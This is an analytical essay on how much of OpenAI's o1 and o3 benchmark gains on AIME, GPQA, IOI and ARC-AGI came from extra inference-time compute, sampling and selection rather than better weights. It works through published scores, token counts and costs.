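# How much of the o1 and o3 benchmark gains came from inference-time compute rather than a better model

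## What changed between GPT-4o and the o-series

OpenAI's o1 and o3, released in 2024 and 2025, are large language models that write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. On tests of mathematics, science and programming, they scored far above GPT-4o, the company's main model when o1 appeared. They also used far more computation on each question. Their higher scores came partly from a better model and partly from letting the model work for longer, but the two contributions are hard to separate because the training is a large part of why the longer work helped.

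### From chat models to reasoning models

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). It is a chat model, meaning one that answers without a long trained reasoning phase. Like other language models, it produces text one token (roughly three quarters of an English word) at a time. For each token, the model runs its whole network over the text so far, picks a token and appends it. Each pass takes about the same amount of computation whether the next token is "the" or the last digit of a difficult sum. If the weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed, using more computation on a question therefore means generating more tokens. The computation used to answer a question is called inference-time compute, or test-time compute.

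A model can use more tokens by writing down intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models eight worked examples before asking a question. In one question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Without retraining, the largest models more than doubled their scores this way on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

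Two of the paper's other results suggest that this gain depended on the model's ability to write useful reasoning, and not only on extra inference-time compute. In one control, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. The dots gave it extra computation without any written reasoning, and it scored about the same as it did without a chain. An equation is shorter than a full written solution, so this control tests only a modest amount of extra computation. In the other result, models well below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

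Reinforcement learning is a way to make a model better at working through problems step by step. The model attempts a problem and receives a reward if it succeeds, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. If the problems are checkable, such as maths questions with a known final answer or programs that must pass a set of tests, a computer can assign the rewards and nobody has to write worked solutions. A reasoning model is one trained largely in this way to write a long chain of thought before it answers. GPT-4o can also write out steps, but it lacks the long phase of training aimed at making those steps lead to correct answers.

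OpenAI has kept its own method private, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a comparable one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a base model, one fresh from its initial training on text, and had it write 16 attempts at each question. A correct final answer earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

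advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training pushes the model towards the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones.

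That reward gave no credit for length, but the responses still grew to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Over the same run, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both score and response length jumped visibly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The training log alone is not enough to tell whether that jump came from training or from inference, because the weights and the length of the reasoning were changing together.

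According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalled that the team had wondered how to enable backtracking and self-correction. He said that when they tried letting the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, these behaviours appeared almost on their own.

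### Four models, two names

The names "o1" and "o3" each cover more than one model, which matters for anyone comparing scores.

| Model | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Early version, open to ChatGPT subscribers and some developers |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | General release |
| o3 preview | 20 December 2024 | Announced with benchmark scores, no public release |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | General release of a different model |

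OpenAI (2024) introduced o1-preview as the first in a series of models "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". OpenAI's research post from the same day included scores for o1 itself, which was still in development. The full o1 model became generally available that December, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 and o4 explained*.

The gap between the preview and released versions of o3 is wider. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, published the preview's results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Four months later, in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it reported that, according to OpenAI, the released o3 was a different model that was tuned for chat and products, could take images, and used less test-time compute than the preview. The preview's score is therefore weak evidence of how well the released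 version performs.

In its release post for o3, OpenAI (2025) reported pushing "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning".

### How a score can rise

A benchmark score can go up because better weights let the model get more right with the same number of tokens, or because the model writes a longer chain of thought. It can also go up because someone runs the model many times on each question to collect more samples, or uses a better rule for choosing among them. A launch chart may combine all of these in a single bar, and the label beside the number is often the only clue to which ones contributed.

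To illustrate the common labels, suppose a model answers one question ten times. It answers 72 six times, and 36, 27, 70 and 144 once each.

| Measure | What counts as success | If 72 is correct | If 36 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single sample is right (averaged over the ten) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| cons@10 | The most common answer is right | 1 | 0 |
| pass@10 | At least one of the ten is right | 1 | 1 |
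| Re-ranking | The sample that a scoring model rates highest is right | 1 if the scorer picks any of the six | 1 only if it picks that one sample |

For each measure, the benchmark score is the average of these results across all the questions. Pass@1 is the closest to ordinary use, where a person asks once and accepts the answer.

Cons@k, short for consensus among k samples, is majority voting. The method goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), where accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew from 1 to 40. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that many different lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If each sample is right 60% of the time and no two wrong answers coincide, a vote among ten samples succeeds more than 99% of the time.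 But voting amplifies whatever the model already favours, so in the last column of the table, a one-in-ten chance of being right becomes a certain failure.

Pass@k is the most generous measure, because it leaves open how anyone would find the correct sample. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the usual way to estimate it. Draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

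pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples are wrong. With one correct sample in ten, pass@3 is 0.30; with six in ten it is about 0.97. For a programming task with a complete set of tests, pass@k is a score a user could really obtain, since the tests reveal which program works. For a maths question with no answer key it is closer to an upper bound.

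Brown also said in the interview that more time and more attempts help with Sudoku because a solution is hard to find but easy to check. He contrasted this with factual recall, since thinking longer won't help someone who does not know the capital of Bhutan.

Re-ranking falls between voting and pass@k. A separate model scores every sample and the system submits the highest-rated one, so the result depends on the scoring model as much as on the model that wrote the samples. o1's highest launch score on AIME came from re-ranking 1,000 samples.

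The number of samples drawn in an evaluation can differ from the number used to produce each answer. DeepSeek ran each AIME question 64 times to measure pass@1, but it scored each answer separately and averaged the results to reduce noise, so each answer used one sample's worth of computation. The same 64 runs can also produce a cons@64 score, which grades only the most common answer, so each submitted answer uses 64 samples' worth of computation.

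### A curve, not a score

A model's benchmark score therefore depends on how much inference-time compute it may use. Plotting the score against that compute, usually with compute on a logarithmic axis, gives an accuracy-compute curve, and a headline score is one point on it. OpenAI's launch post for o1 included such a curve for AIME, with accuracy rising as the model spent more compute at test time, and a similar one for training compute. With the same weights, the released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

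Picking points carelessly can make two models look further apart than they are, or closer together. Here are two invented models, with their accuracy at four budgets:

| Tokens per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 24% |
| 4,000 | 28% | 40% |
| 16,000 | 34% | 56% |
| 64,000 | 36% | 70% |

B scores higher than A at every token budget in the table, but the gap shown in an announcement depends on the budget each model gets. B leads by 50 points with 64,000 tokens against A's 1,000, but by only 4 points with 4,000 tokens against A's 64,000. If B gets 1,000 tokens and A gets 64,000, A scores higher.

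A matched-budget comparison, which gives both models the same inference-time compute, removes the worst distortions but still does not produce a single answer. The gap is 4 points at 1,000 tokens and 34 at 64,000, because B gains more from each increase in budget. That steeper slope is due partly to the model and partly to the compute, so the same two curves can be used to argue for either "mostly compute" or "mostly model".

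Measured curves also show that training and inference compute can substitute for each other. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To reach 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million inference tokens, roughly fourteen times the 111,000 or so that the more heavily trained models needed. This substitution has limits, and Brown too acknowledged that returns diminish as inference time increases.

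### Why the split matters

A developer pays for training once, so the training cost per question falls as more people use the model. An improvement that needs thirty times the tokens adds to the cost of every question. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its existing base model into R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. If the longer answers each cost one extra cent (an invented figure), the extra inference would cost more than that training after about 29 million questions.

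The long-run size of that burden is disputed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make productive use of longer outputs, so developers must keep paying for inference to get the gains. Epoch AI agreed with much of this, but objected that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly and that data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited. Both objections seem fair. Falling prices make the same score cheaper to reach later, but they don't change how much of it came from extra computation.

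Outsiders lack some of the most important facts for estimating how much of o1's and o3's gains came from inference-time compute rather than a better model. OpenAI has not published o1's base model, its size or its training recipe. In the o1 system card, the safety document that accompanies the release, OpenAI (2024) disclosed little more than that the model was pre-trained on a mix of public, licensed and in-house data and then trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI (2025) was about as brief in the o3 system card, describing the method as "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users a summary.

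When ARC Prize tested the o3 preview, it suggested that the system searched over many possible chains of thought and used a second model to judge them, but it labelled this as speculation. If it is right, the judge's contribution to the scores belongs to the method of selecting answers, not to the model that writes them. Using GPT-4o as a stand-in for o1 before its reasoning training also assumes that o1 was built from GPT-4o or an equally strong model. If OpenAI started from a better base model, part of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 comes from pre-training, and measuring the length of o1's reasoning would not reveal it.

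## What settings lay behind o1's launch scores

OpenAI's launch post for o1 lists the number of samples behind each answer for most of the scores. OpenAI said that o1 ran at its "maximal test-time compute setting" unless otherwise specified, but gave no token counts, running times or costs. Readers can therefore estimate how much the extra samples contributed, but not how much the longer reasoning did.

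### The scores and their labels

An appendix to the post compares GPT-4o with the two new models. These are the main rows, in percent except for Codeforces:

| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024 | cons@64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | pass@1 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | cons@64 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
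| MATH | pass@1 | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU | pass@1 | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |
| Codeforces | Elo rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

MATH is a set of competition math problems, and MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects. Codeforces is a programming-contest site, and OpenAI simulated its contests, allowing ten submissions. o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 points on AIME but by less than 3 on MMLU, where GPT-4o's score left little room for improvement.

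OpenAI's published figures differ slightly. In the text of the post, GPT-4o scores 12% on AIME, or 1.8 problems out of 15, which matches neither the 9.3% for a single sample nor the 13.4% for a vote. In a post on o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model released the same day, OpenAI (2024) reported 53.6% for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond instead of 50.6%. When OpenAI (2024) released o1 to developers that December, it reported o1-preview's AIME score as 42.0%, down from 44.6%. OpenAI didn't explain any of these differences. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so two or three points are less than one problem. Using 12% instead of 9.3% would only cut the AIME gap from 65 points to 62.

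It is less clear what "maximal" meant, or whether customers could buy that setting. The December release gave developers a control called `reasoning_effort`, but OpenAI did not say whether its highest setting matched the one used at launch. Outside tests suggest that the gap between o1 and GPT-4o does not depend on anything unavailable to the public. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, October 2024) reports that the public o1-preview scored 44.0% on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, against 12.2% for GPT-4o. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, reports results for the December version of o1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after both o1 and GPT-4o had come out, so neither could have memorised the problems. o1 averaged 73.3% over five runs, and GPT-4o averaged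 7.3%. That 66-point gap is almost the same as the one at launch.

A developer could also inflate a score by reporting a vote as a single sample. Epoch AI compared eight models' self-reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs and found no evidence of this. o1 was not one of the eight, but Balachandran and colleagues measured a single-sample average of 76.7% for it, close to the 77.3% that OpenAI reported at launch.

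### What the extra samples added

OpenAI also reported that o1 reached 93% on AIME when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples per problem. Putting the AIME figures in order gives a rough account of where the points came from:

| Step | Score after the step | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one sample | 9.3 | – |
| o1, one sample | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| o1, vote among 64 samples | 83.3 | 8.9 |
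| o1, re-ranking of 1,000 samples | 93 | about 10 |

o1's 93% is about 84 points higher than GPT-4o's 9.3%. Nearly 19 of those points, a little over a fifth, came from running o1 many times on each problem. The other 65 are the difference between one sample from GPT-4o and one sample from o1.

In the last step in the table, OpenAI increased the number of samples from 64 to 1,000 and also replaced the vote with a scoring model. It published no result for a vote among 1,000 samples, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

 

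*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that voting levelled off at around 100 samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) traces that ceiling to questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. A scoring model can still pick the right answer to some of those questions, so most of the last 10 points probably came from better selection, which is partly a product of training.

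The gain from voting across samples varied by model and benchmark, so no fixed amount can be subtracted from every score. On GPQA Diamond, voting added 5.5 points for GPT-4o and only 0.7 for o1, which shrank the gap between them from 26.7 points to 21.9. On AIME, voting helped o1 more than GPT-4o, and the gap grew from 65.1 points to 69.9.

### How much computation one sample hides

Comparing single samples removes the effect of voting, but it does not give the two models equal budgets, because o1's one sample includes its long hidden chain of thought. Balachandran and colleagues published token counts for both models on GPQA Diamond, including the hidden reasoning:

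| Subject (questions) | GPT-4o tokens | o1 tokens | Ratio | GPT-4o score | o1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (19) | 283 | 2,527 | 8.9 | 55.8% | 63.2% |
| Chemistry (93) | 337 | 4,979 | 14.8 | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Physics (86) | 430 | 2,161 | 5.0 | 57.9% | 90.2% |

The average, weighted by the number of questions, is about 370 tokens per question for GPT-4o and 3,500 for o1, or roughly 9.5 times as many. At that ratio, a vote among 64 o1 samples uses about as many tokens as 600 GPT-4o answers.

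The gains did not track the increase in tokens. o1 gained 32 points in physics with five times the tokens, and slightly less in chemistry with fifteen times the tokens. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that physics problems break down into simple mathematical steps, while biology and chemistry problems may depend more on specialist knowledge. They interpret the long chemistry answers as a sign that models were struggling.

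These counts probably understate how many tokens were used to get the launch scores. They come from the December version of o1, which OpenAI says used 60% fewer reasoning tokens on average than o1-preview. If that average held on GPQA Diamond, o1-preview would have used around 8,800 tokens per question, about 24 times as many as GPT-4o. The ratio may be even larger on AIME, because Balachandran and colleagues found that o1 used orders of magnitude more tokens than the chat models on Omni-MATH, another set of competition problems.

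The December release also offers some evidence that the model itself had improved. It scored 79.2% on AIME, 37 points above o1-preview's 42.0%, even though it used fewer tokens on average. Longer reasoning can hardly explain that gain, unless AIME was an exception to the average or OpenAI ran the test at an unusually high effort setting. OpenAI specified neither the token use on AIME nor the effort setting.

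o1-mini points the same way. OpenAI trained it with the same reinforcement learning pipeline as o1 and priced it 80% below o1-preview, yet it scored 70.0% on AIME to o1-preview's 44.6%. Wu and colleagues found a similar ordering, 62.0% to 44.0%. On GPQA Diamond, which needs broader knowledge, o1-mini fell behind with 60.0%. A low price does not rule out long chains, though, because at a fifth of the price per token a model can write five times as much for the same money.

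### The programming olympiad

The launch post's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, separate the effects of sampling and selection more clearly than the AIME scores do. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered it under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose which to submit using the public test cases, tests it had generated and a learned scoring function.

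| Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random | 156 |
| 50 | By the selection strategy | 213 |
| 10,000 | No selection | 362 |

The score of 156 estimates what the model earns from 50 attempts with no skill in choosing among them. The contest keeps the best result on each part of a problem, so this is not a single-sample score. The increase from 156 to 213 comes from choosing submissions better, since their number stays the same, but choosing well requires a large pool. According to OpenAI's later paper on the contest, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), that pool held 10,000 candidates per problem.

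With 10,000 submissions, the official grader selects the best solutions. The resulting score of 362 just passed the gold-medal threshold and shows what the model could achieve if its successes were reliably identified. Scoring 213 and scoring 362 took about the same amount of generation, so the 149-point difference reflects access to the grader and hardly any extra reasoning. Random choice scored 206 points below a perfect checker, and OpenAI's selection strategy recovered 57 of those points, or about 28%.

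OpenAI gave no IOI score for the ordinary o1, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the extra programming training. The Codeforces ratings come closer to isolating it. Under the same limit of ten submissions, the specially trained model reached 1,807 and o1 reached 1,673.

### Two charts without numbers

The launch post plots o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against reinforcement learning compute in one chart and test-time compute in another. Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis with no numbers on it.

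Without numbers for compute, the charts cannot show how much inference compute would match a given increase in training compute. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points for every doubling of compute in one chart and for every tenfold increase in the other. The two lines can look identical without tick labels, but a gain of 40 points requires 16 times the compute in the first chart and 10,000 times in the second. Later estimates of the slopes have to start from the spacing of the dots. OpenAI did mark token counts when it plotted accuracy against answer length for its open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

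OpenAI also did not say whether it held the length of o1's reasoning fixed as training went on in the training chart. DeepSeek's model wrote longer answers as its training progressed, and if o1 did the same, some of the rise in the chart came from more inference-time compute.

Toby Ord objected to how people read such charts in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each equal step in accuracy multiplies the compute by the same factor, even though it looks like steady progress. Ord called this exponential growth in compute the characteristic signature of brute force, meaning repeated attempts with the same basic approach. He noted that Brown and colleagues' curves for plain repeated sampling also look straight between about 20% and 80%. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force,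 but thought that OpenAI's data provided little evidence either way.

A small calculation supports him on the shape of the line. If one sample solves a problem with probability p, then at least one of k independent samples solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take five problems with success rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and average the results:

| Samples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
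|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share solved | 2% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

Between 10 and 10,000 samples, every tenfold increase adds 20 points. The line is straight because the problems vary so widely in difficulty, and the model never gets better at reasoning. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines how smooth overall curves arise when simple arithmetic predicts something different for each problem. Balachandran and colleagues found the same straight line with a real model. They sampled GPT-4o up to 256 times on the 2025 AIME and counted a problem as solved if any sample was right, and accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of calls.

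The two differ more clearly in what the vertical axis measures than in the line itself. Curves for repeated sampling usually assume a perfect checker, whereas OpenAI graded o1 on one submitted answer. Without a checker, repeated sampling does much worse. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 for a small Llama model on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best method for picking an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. In OpenAI's own table, a vote among 64 samples raised GPT-4o's AIME score by just 4 points, so sampling GPT-4o and voting would not have produced o1's scores.

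o1's single answer could still come from an internal search that makes many attempts and uses a good judge to choose among them. OpenAI had a judge of some quality, since its scoring function raised o1's score from 83% to 93%. But recognising a correct solution without an answer key is also a trained ability, so even the success of a brute-force search like this would come partly from the model.

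## What o3's ARC-AGI and FrontierMath scores were measured with

When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, most of the attention went to its scores of 87.5% on ARC-AGI and about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. ARC Prize published token counts with its scores, though OpenAI had left such counts out of its launch post for o1. OpenAI said little about how it ran FrontierMath beyond mentioning "aggressive" settings.

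An ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

ARC Prize ran the preview on 400 public tasks and on 100 semi-private ones, which it keeps unpublished. There is also a fully private test, but *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* points out that o3 could not take it, because o3 runs only through OpenAI's servers and not on the competition's. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize used 6 samples per task in one run and 1,024 in another. The last two columns here come from dividing its totals:

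| Task set | Samples | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per task | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 335,000 | 55,800 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 57 million | 55,700 |
| Public (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 278,000 | 46,300 |
| Public (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23.8 million | 23,200 |

### What 170 times the compute bought

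Both semi-private ARC-AGI runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample. The larger run generated 1,024 chains of thought instead of six, but they were no longer on average. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, nevertheless described that run as asking o3 "to think longer", according to Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a transcript of OpenAI's livestream.

That makes the two runs a fairly clean test of extra sampling, assuming OpenAI used the same weights for both. Using about 170 times the compute raised the score by 11.8 points, an average of about 5 points per tenfold increase. Two measurements aren't enough to show whether the gain was steady, and most of it may have come in the first hundred samples.

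The scores are also imprecise because the test had only 100 tasks. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 4.3 points for the 6-sample run and 3.3 for the 1,024-sample run. If the two runs had used different tasks, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 1 to 22 points. They used the same tasks, which removes some of the random variation. If the larger run solved every task the smaller one did, the interval narrows to roughly 5 to 18 points. The extra samples very probably helped, but the estimate of 5 points per tenfold increase is imprecise.

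On the same semi-private set, the earlier models GPT-4o and o1-preview scored 5% and 18% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). Some lists of the o-series' progress give 21% for o1-preview, which is its score on the public tasks. The table below shows each step in percentage points and in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which a percentage point counts for more near 0% or 100%.

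| Model | Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| o1-preview | 18% | 13.0 | 1.43 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 57.7 | 2.65 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 11.8 | 0.81 |

Increasing the number of samples from 6 to 1,024 accounts for 14% of the gap between GPT-4o's score and the top score when measured in percentage points, and 17% when measured in log-odds. The log-odds share is higher because the extra samples cut the failure rate almost in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

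The remaining 83 to 86% should not be credited to a better model. The 6-sample run, which ARC Prize called "high-efficiency" and others have called "low compute", used 335,000 tokens per task. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists an average of 22,000 tokens for o1 at its high setting, which scored 35%. The lowest-compute o3 run therefore used about fifteen times as many tokens as the highest-compute o1 run in that list, and a single o3 sample was about two and a half times as long as o1's average total per task.

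The 57.7-point gain from o1-preview to o3 combines the effects of new weights, longer reasoning and six samples instead of one. OpenAI and ARC Prize published no score for a single o3 sample, so how much the extra samples contributed is uncertain. If the gain of 5 points per tenfold increase in samples held all the way down to one sample, o3 would have scored about 72% with one. The true figure could well be lower, since voting often helps most over the first few dozen samples.

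### How the samples became one answer

ARC Prize gave the number of samples but not the rule for combining them. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter post, argued that it was probably a majority vote. At o1's rate of $60 per million tokens, a cost of about $5,000 per task would buy some 80 million tokens. No model of the time could write that much in one chain, which encouraged speculation about an elaborate search. But 80 million tokens split across 1,024 separate samples is about 78,000 each, a plausible length for one chain of thought. The token totals give a lower figure of about 56,000 per sample.

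Interconnects also cited a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, generates several answers in parallel and submits the most common one. None of this is a disclosure by OpenAI, but choosing the most common answer is the simplest method that fits the numbers.

A vote could also produce the gain without better reasoning. Suppose o3 draws the right grid 40% of the time and one particular wrong grid 30% of the time, and its other attempts are all different. A vote among 6 samples is then right about 60% of the time, with ties broken at random, while a vote among 1,024 is almost always right. If OpenAI did use a vote, the extra samples mostly helped on tasks where o3's most common answer was already the right one.

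The running times are harder to interpret because ARC Prize did not explain how it measured them. It listed 1.3 minutes per task with 6 samples and 13.8 minutes with 1,024, so many of the samples must have run in parallel. But writing 56,000 tokens in 1.3 minutes requires over 700 tokens per second, which is very fast for a large model. Perhaps each "sample" was several streams of work, which would be evidence of a search. Or perhaps ARC Prize ran many tasks at once and divided the total time by the number of tasks.

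### Two odd rows and a moving price

The sample and token counts in the public-set rows are less consistent. The larger run used 171 times as many samples as the smaller one but only 86 times as many tokens. At the smaller run's 46,300 tokens per sample, it would have used about 19 billion tokens, but ARC Prize listed half that. ARC Prize didn't explain the difference, but the token count may have left out half the samples, or the run may have used fewer than 1,024 samples on some tasks.

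The discrepancy has little effect on the main result. On the public set, the extra samples added 8.7 points, which is 4.5 points per tenfold increase in compute if compute rose 86 times and 3.9 if it rose 171 times. Both rates are close to the semi-private figure, and the public set's 400 tasks make the gain less likely to be due to chance.

The costs have a different problem. o3 had no price in December 2024, so ARC Prize borrowed the price of another OpenAI model, and it has changed its choice twice. Multiplying the semi-private token counts by each price gives:

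| Reference price | Per million tokens | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the March revision had raised the estimated cost of the larger run from around $3,000 per task to possibly $30,000. Toby Ord had earlier argued that o3's extreme costs made it less impressive, and many people had told him that the price would soon come down. Ord (2025) checked in April and found that it had gone up tenfold.

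ARC Prize's latest update to the table seems to have left out one row. The table still lists $66,772 for the 6-sample run on the public set, which is about $600 per million tokens, while the other three rows work out to $80. ARC Prize originally listed $6,677 for that run, based on o1's price. At $80 per million tokens, it would be about $8,900. The uncorrected figure makes a public task look six times as expensive as a semi-private one, even though it used fewer tokens.

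Whether o3 qualified for the public leaderboard depends on which model's price is used. The rules, as Interconnects quotes them, allowed $10,000 for all 500 tasks in the two sets. The two 6-sample runs together used 144.5 million tokens, which would cost about $8,700 at o1's price, $11,600 at o3-pro's and $86,700 at o1-pro's. Only o1's price keeps the total within the limit. Since the amount of computation is the same at all three prices, it is better to work from the token counts and treat the dollar figures as rough.

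### Practice tasks, large grids and a different release

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. ARC Prize provides these tasks for training, and they are separate from the tasks in both test sets. But training on the same kind of puzzle could account for part of the jump from o1-preview. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training when it published the scores, so it could not say how much the data had helped.

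*o3 oh my*, a collection of reactions to the announcement, quotes OpenAI's Rhythm Garg as saying that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, that the final model had no extra tuning for particular domains, and that the team wasn't thinking about ARC when it trained o3. During the livestream, however, one presenter called ARC a benchmark "we've been targeting", and another quickly added that OpenAI had not done specific work on it.

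The gain from the practice tasks counts as training, since their effect is in the weights, but it is a narrower improvement than better general reasoning. If both runs used the same weights, practice can't by itself explain the 11.8 points between them, though it may have made the right answer common enough for a vote to select it.

Mike Bober-Irizar, also quoted in *o3 oh my*, found that language models, unlike people, do much worse on ARC tasks as the grids get larger. o1-mini solved 80% fewer tasks when the puzzles were enlarged, even though the solutions were the same. The models receive each grid as text, with digits for colours, and Bober-Irizar argued that o3 was the first to handle grids of the usual size reliably. If so, some of the 57.7-point jump came from o3 becoming able to read the puzzles reliably, and the jump exaggerates how much its reasoning improved. Reading the grids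 better would still be an improvement in the model, or in what it could do with longer reasoning, but not necessarily the kind that ARC-AGI is supposed to measure.

Clever prompting probably isn't part of the explanation. Kamradt was surprised by how simple the prompt was, and Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI said he just wrote down a format that looked clean.

The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI at low effort and 53% at medium, far below the preview's 75.7%. The two versions differed in model, test-time compute and product tuning. According to OpenAI, the released version also had no direct training on ARC-AGI, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the tasks are public. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and no published test varies them one at a time, so the gap doesn't show how much test-time compute contributed.

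The released scores are based on incomplete results. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. ARC Prize warned against using the 82% figure because the tasks o3 answered first tended to be easier.

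The partial results show that o3 wasted extra reasoning on some tasks. When it reached the same answer at medium and high effort, it consistently used more tokens at high effort. Wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones, probably because o3 kept working on tasks that were hard for it.

A later result suggests that more compute alone did not restore the preview's score. Epoch AI's benchmark page *GPT-5* lists 59% on ARC-AGI-1 for a model OpenAI released on 10 June 2025, the day o3-pro came out. That is 17 points below the preview's score with 6 samples. Without token counts for both models, this is only weak evidence that training on ARC tasks, or some other difference in the weights, contributed to the gap.

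### Was it brute force?

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI and co-founded ARC Prize, considered the result a breakthrough. He wrote in the December post that the scores did not come from brute-force compute alone, and that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced them.

The 6-sample score is the best evidence for his view, because o3 got three-quarters of the tasks right with only six tries at each, which is far from an exhaustive search. The comparison with GPT-4 needs some qualification, though, because trying many possibilities can account for much of a high score on these puzzles. Ryan Greenblatt had already reached 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task and checking them against the examples. ARC Prize says that a search with no AI can solve about half of ARC-AGI, though it estimates that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per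 task.

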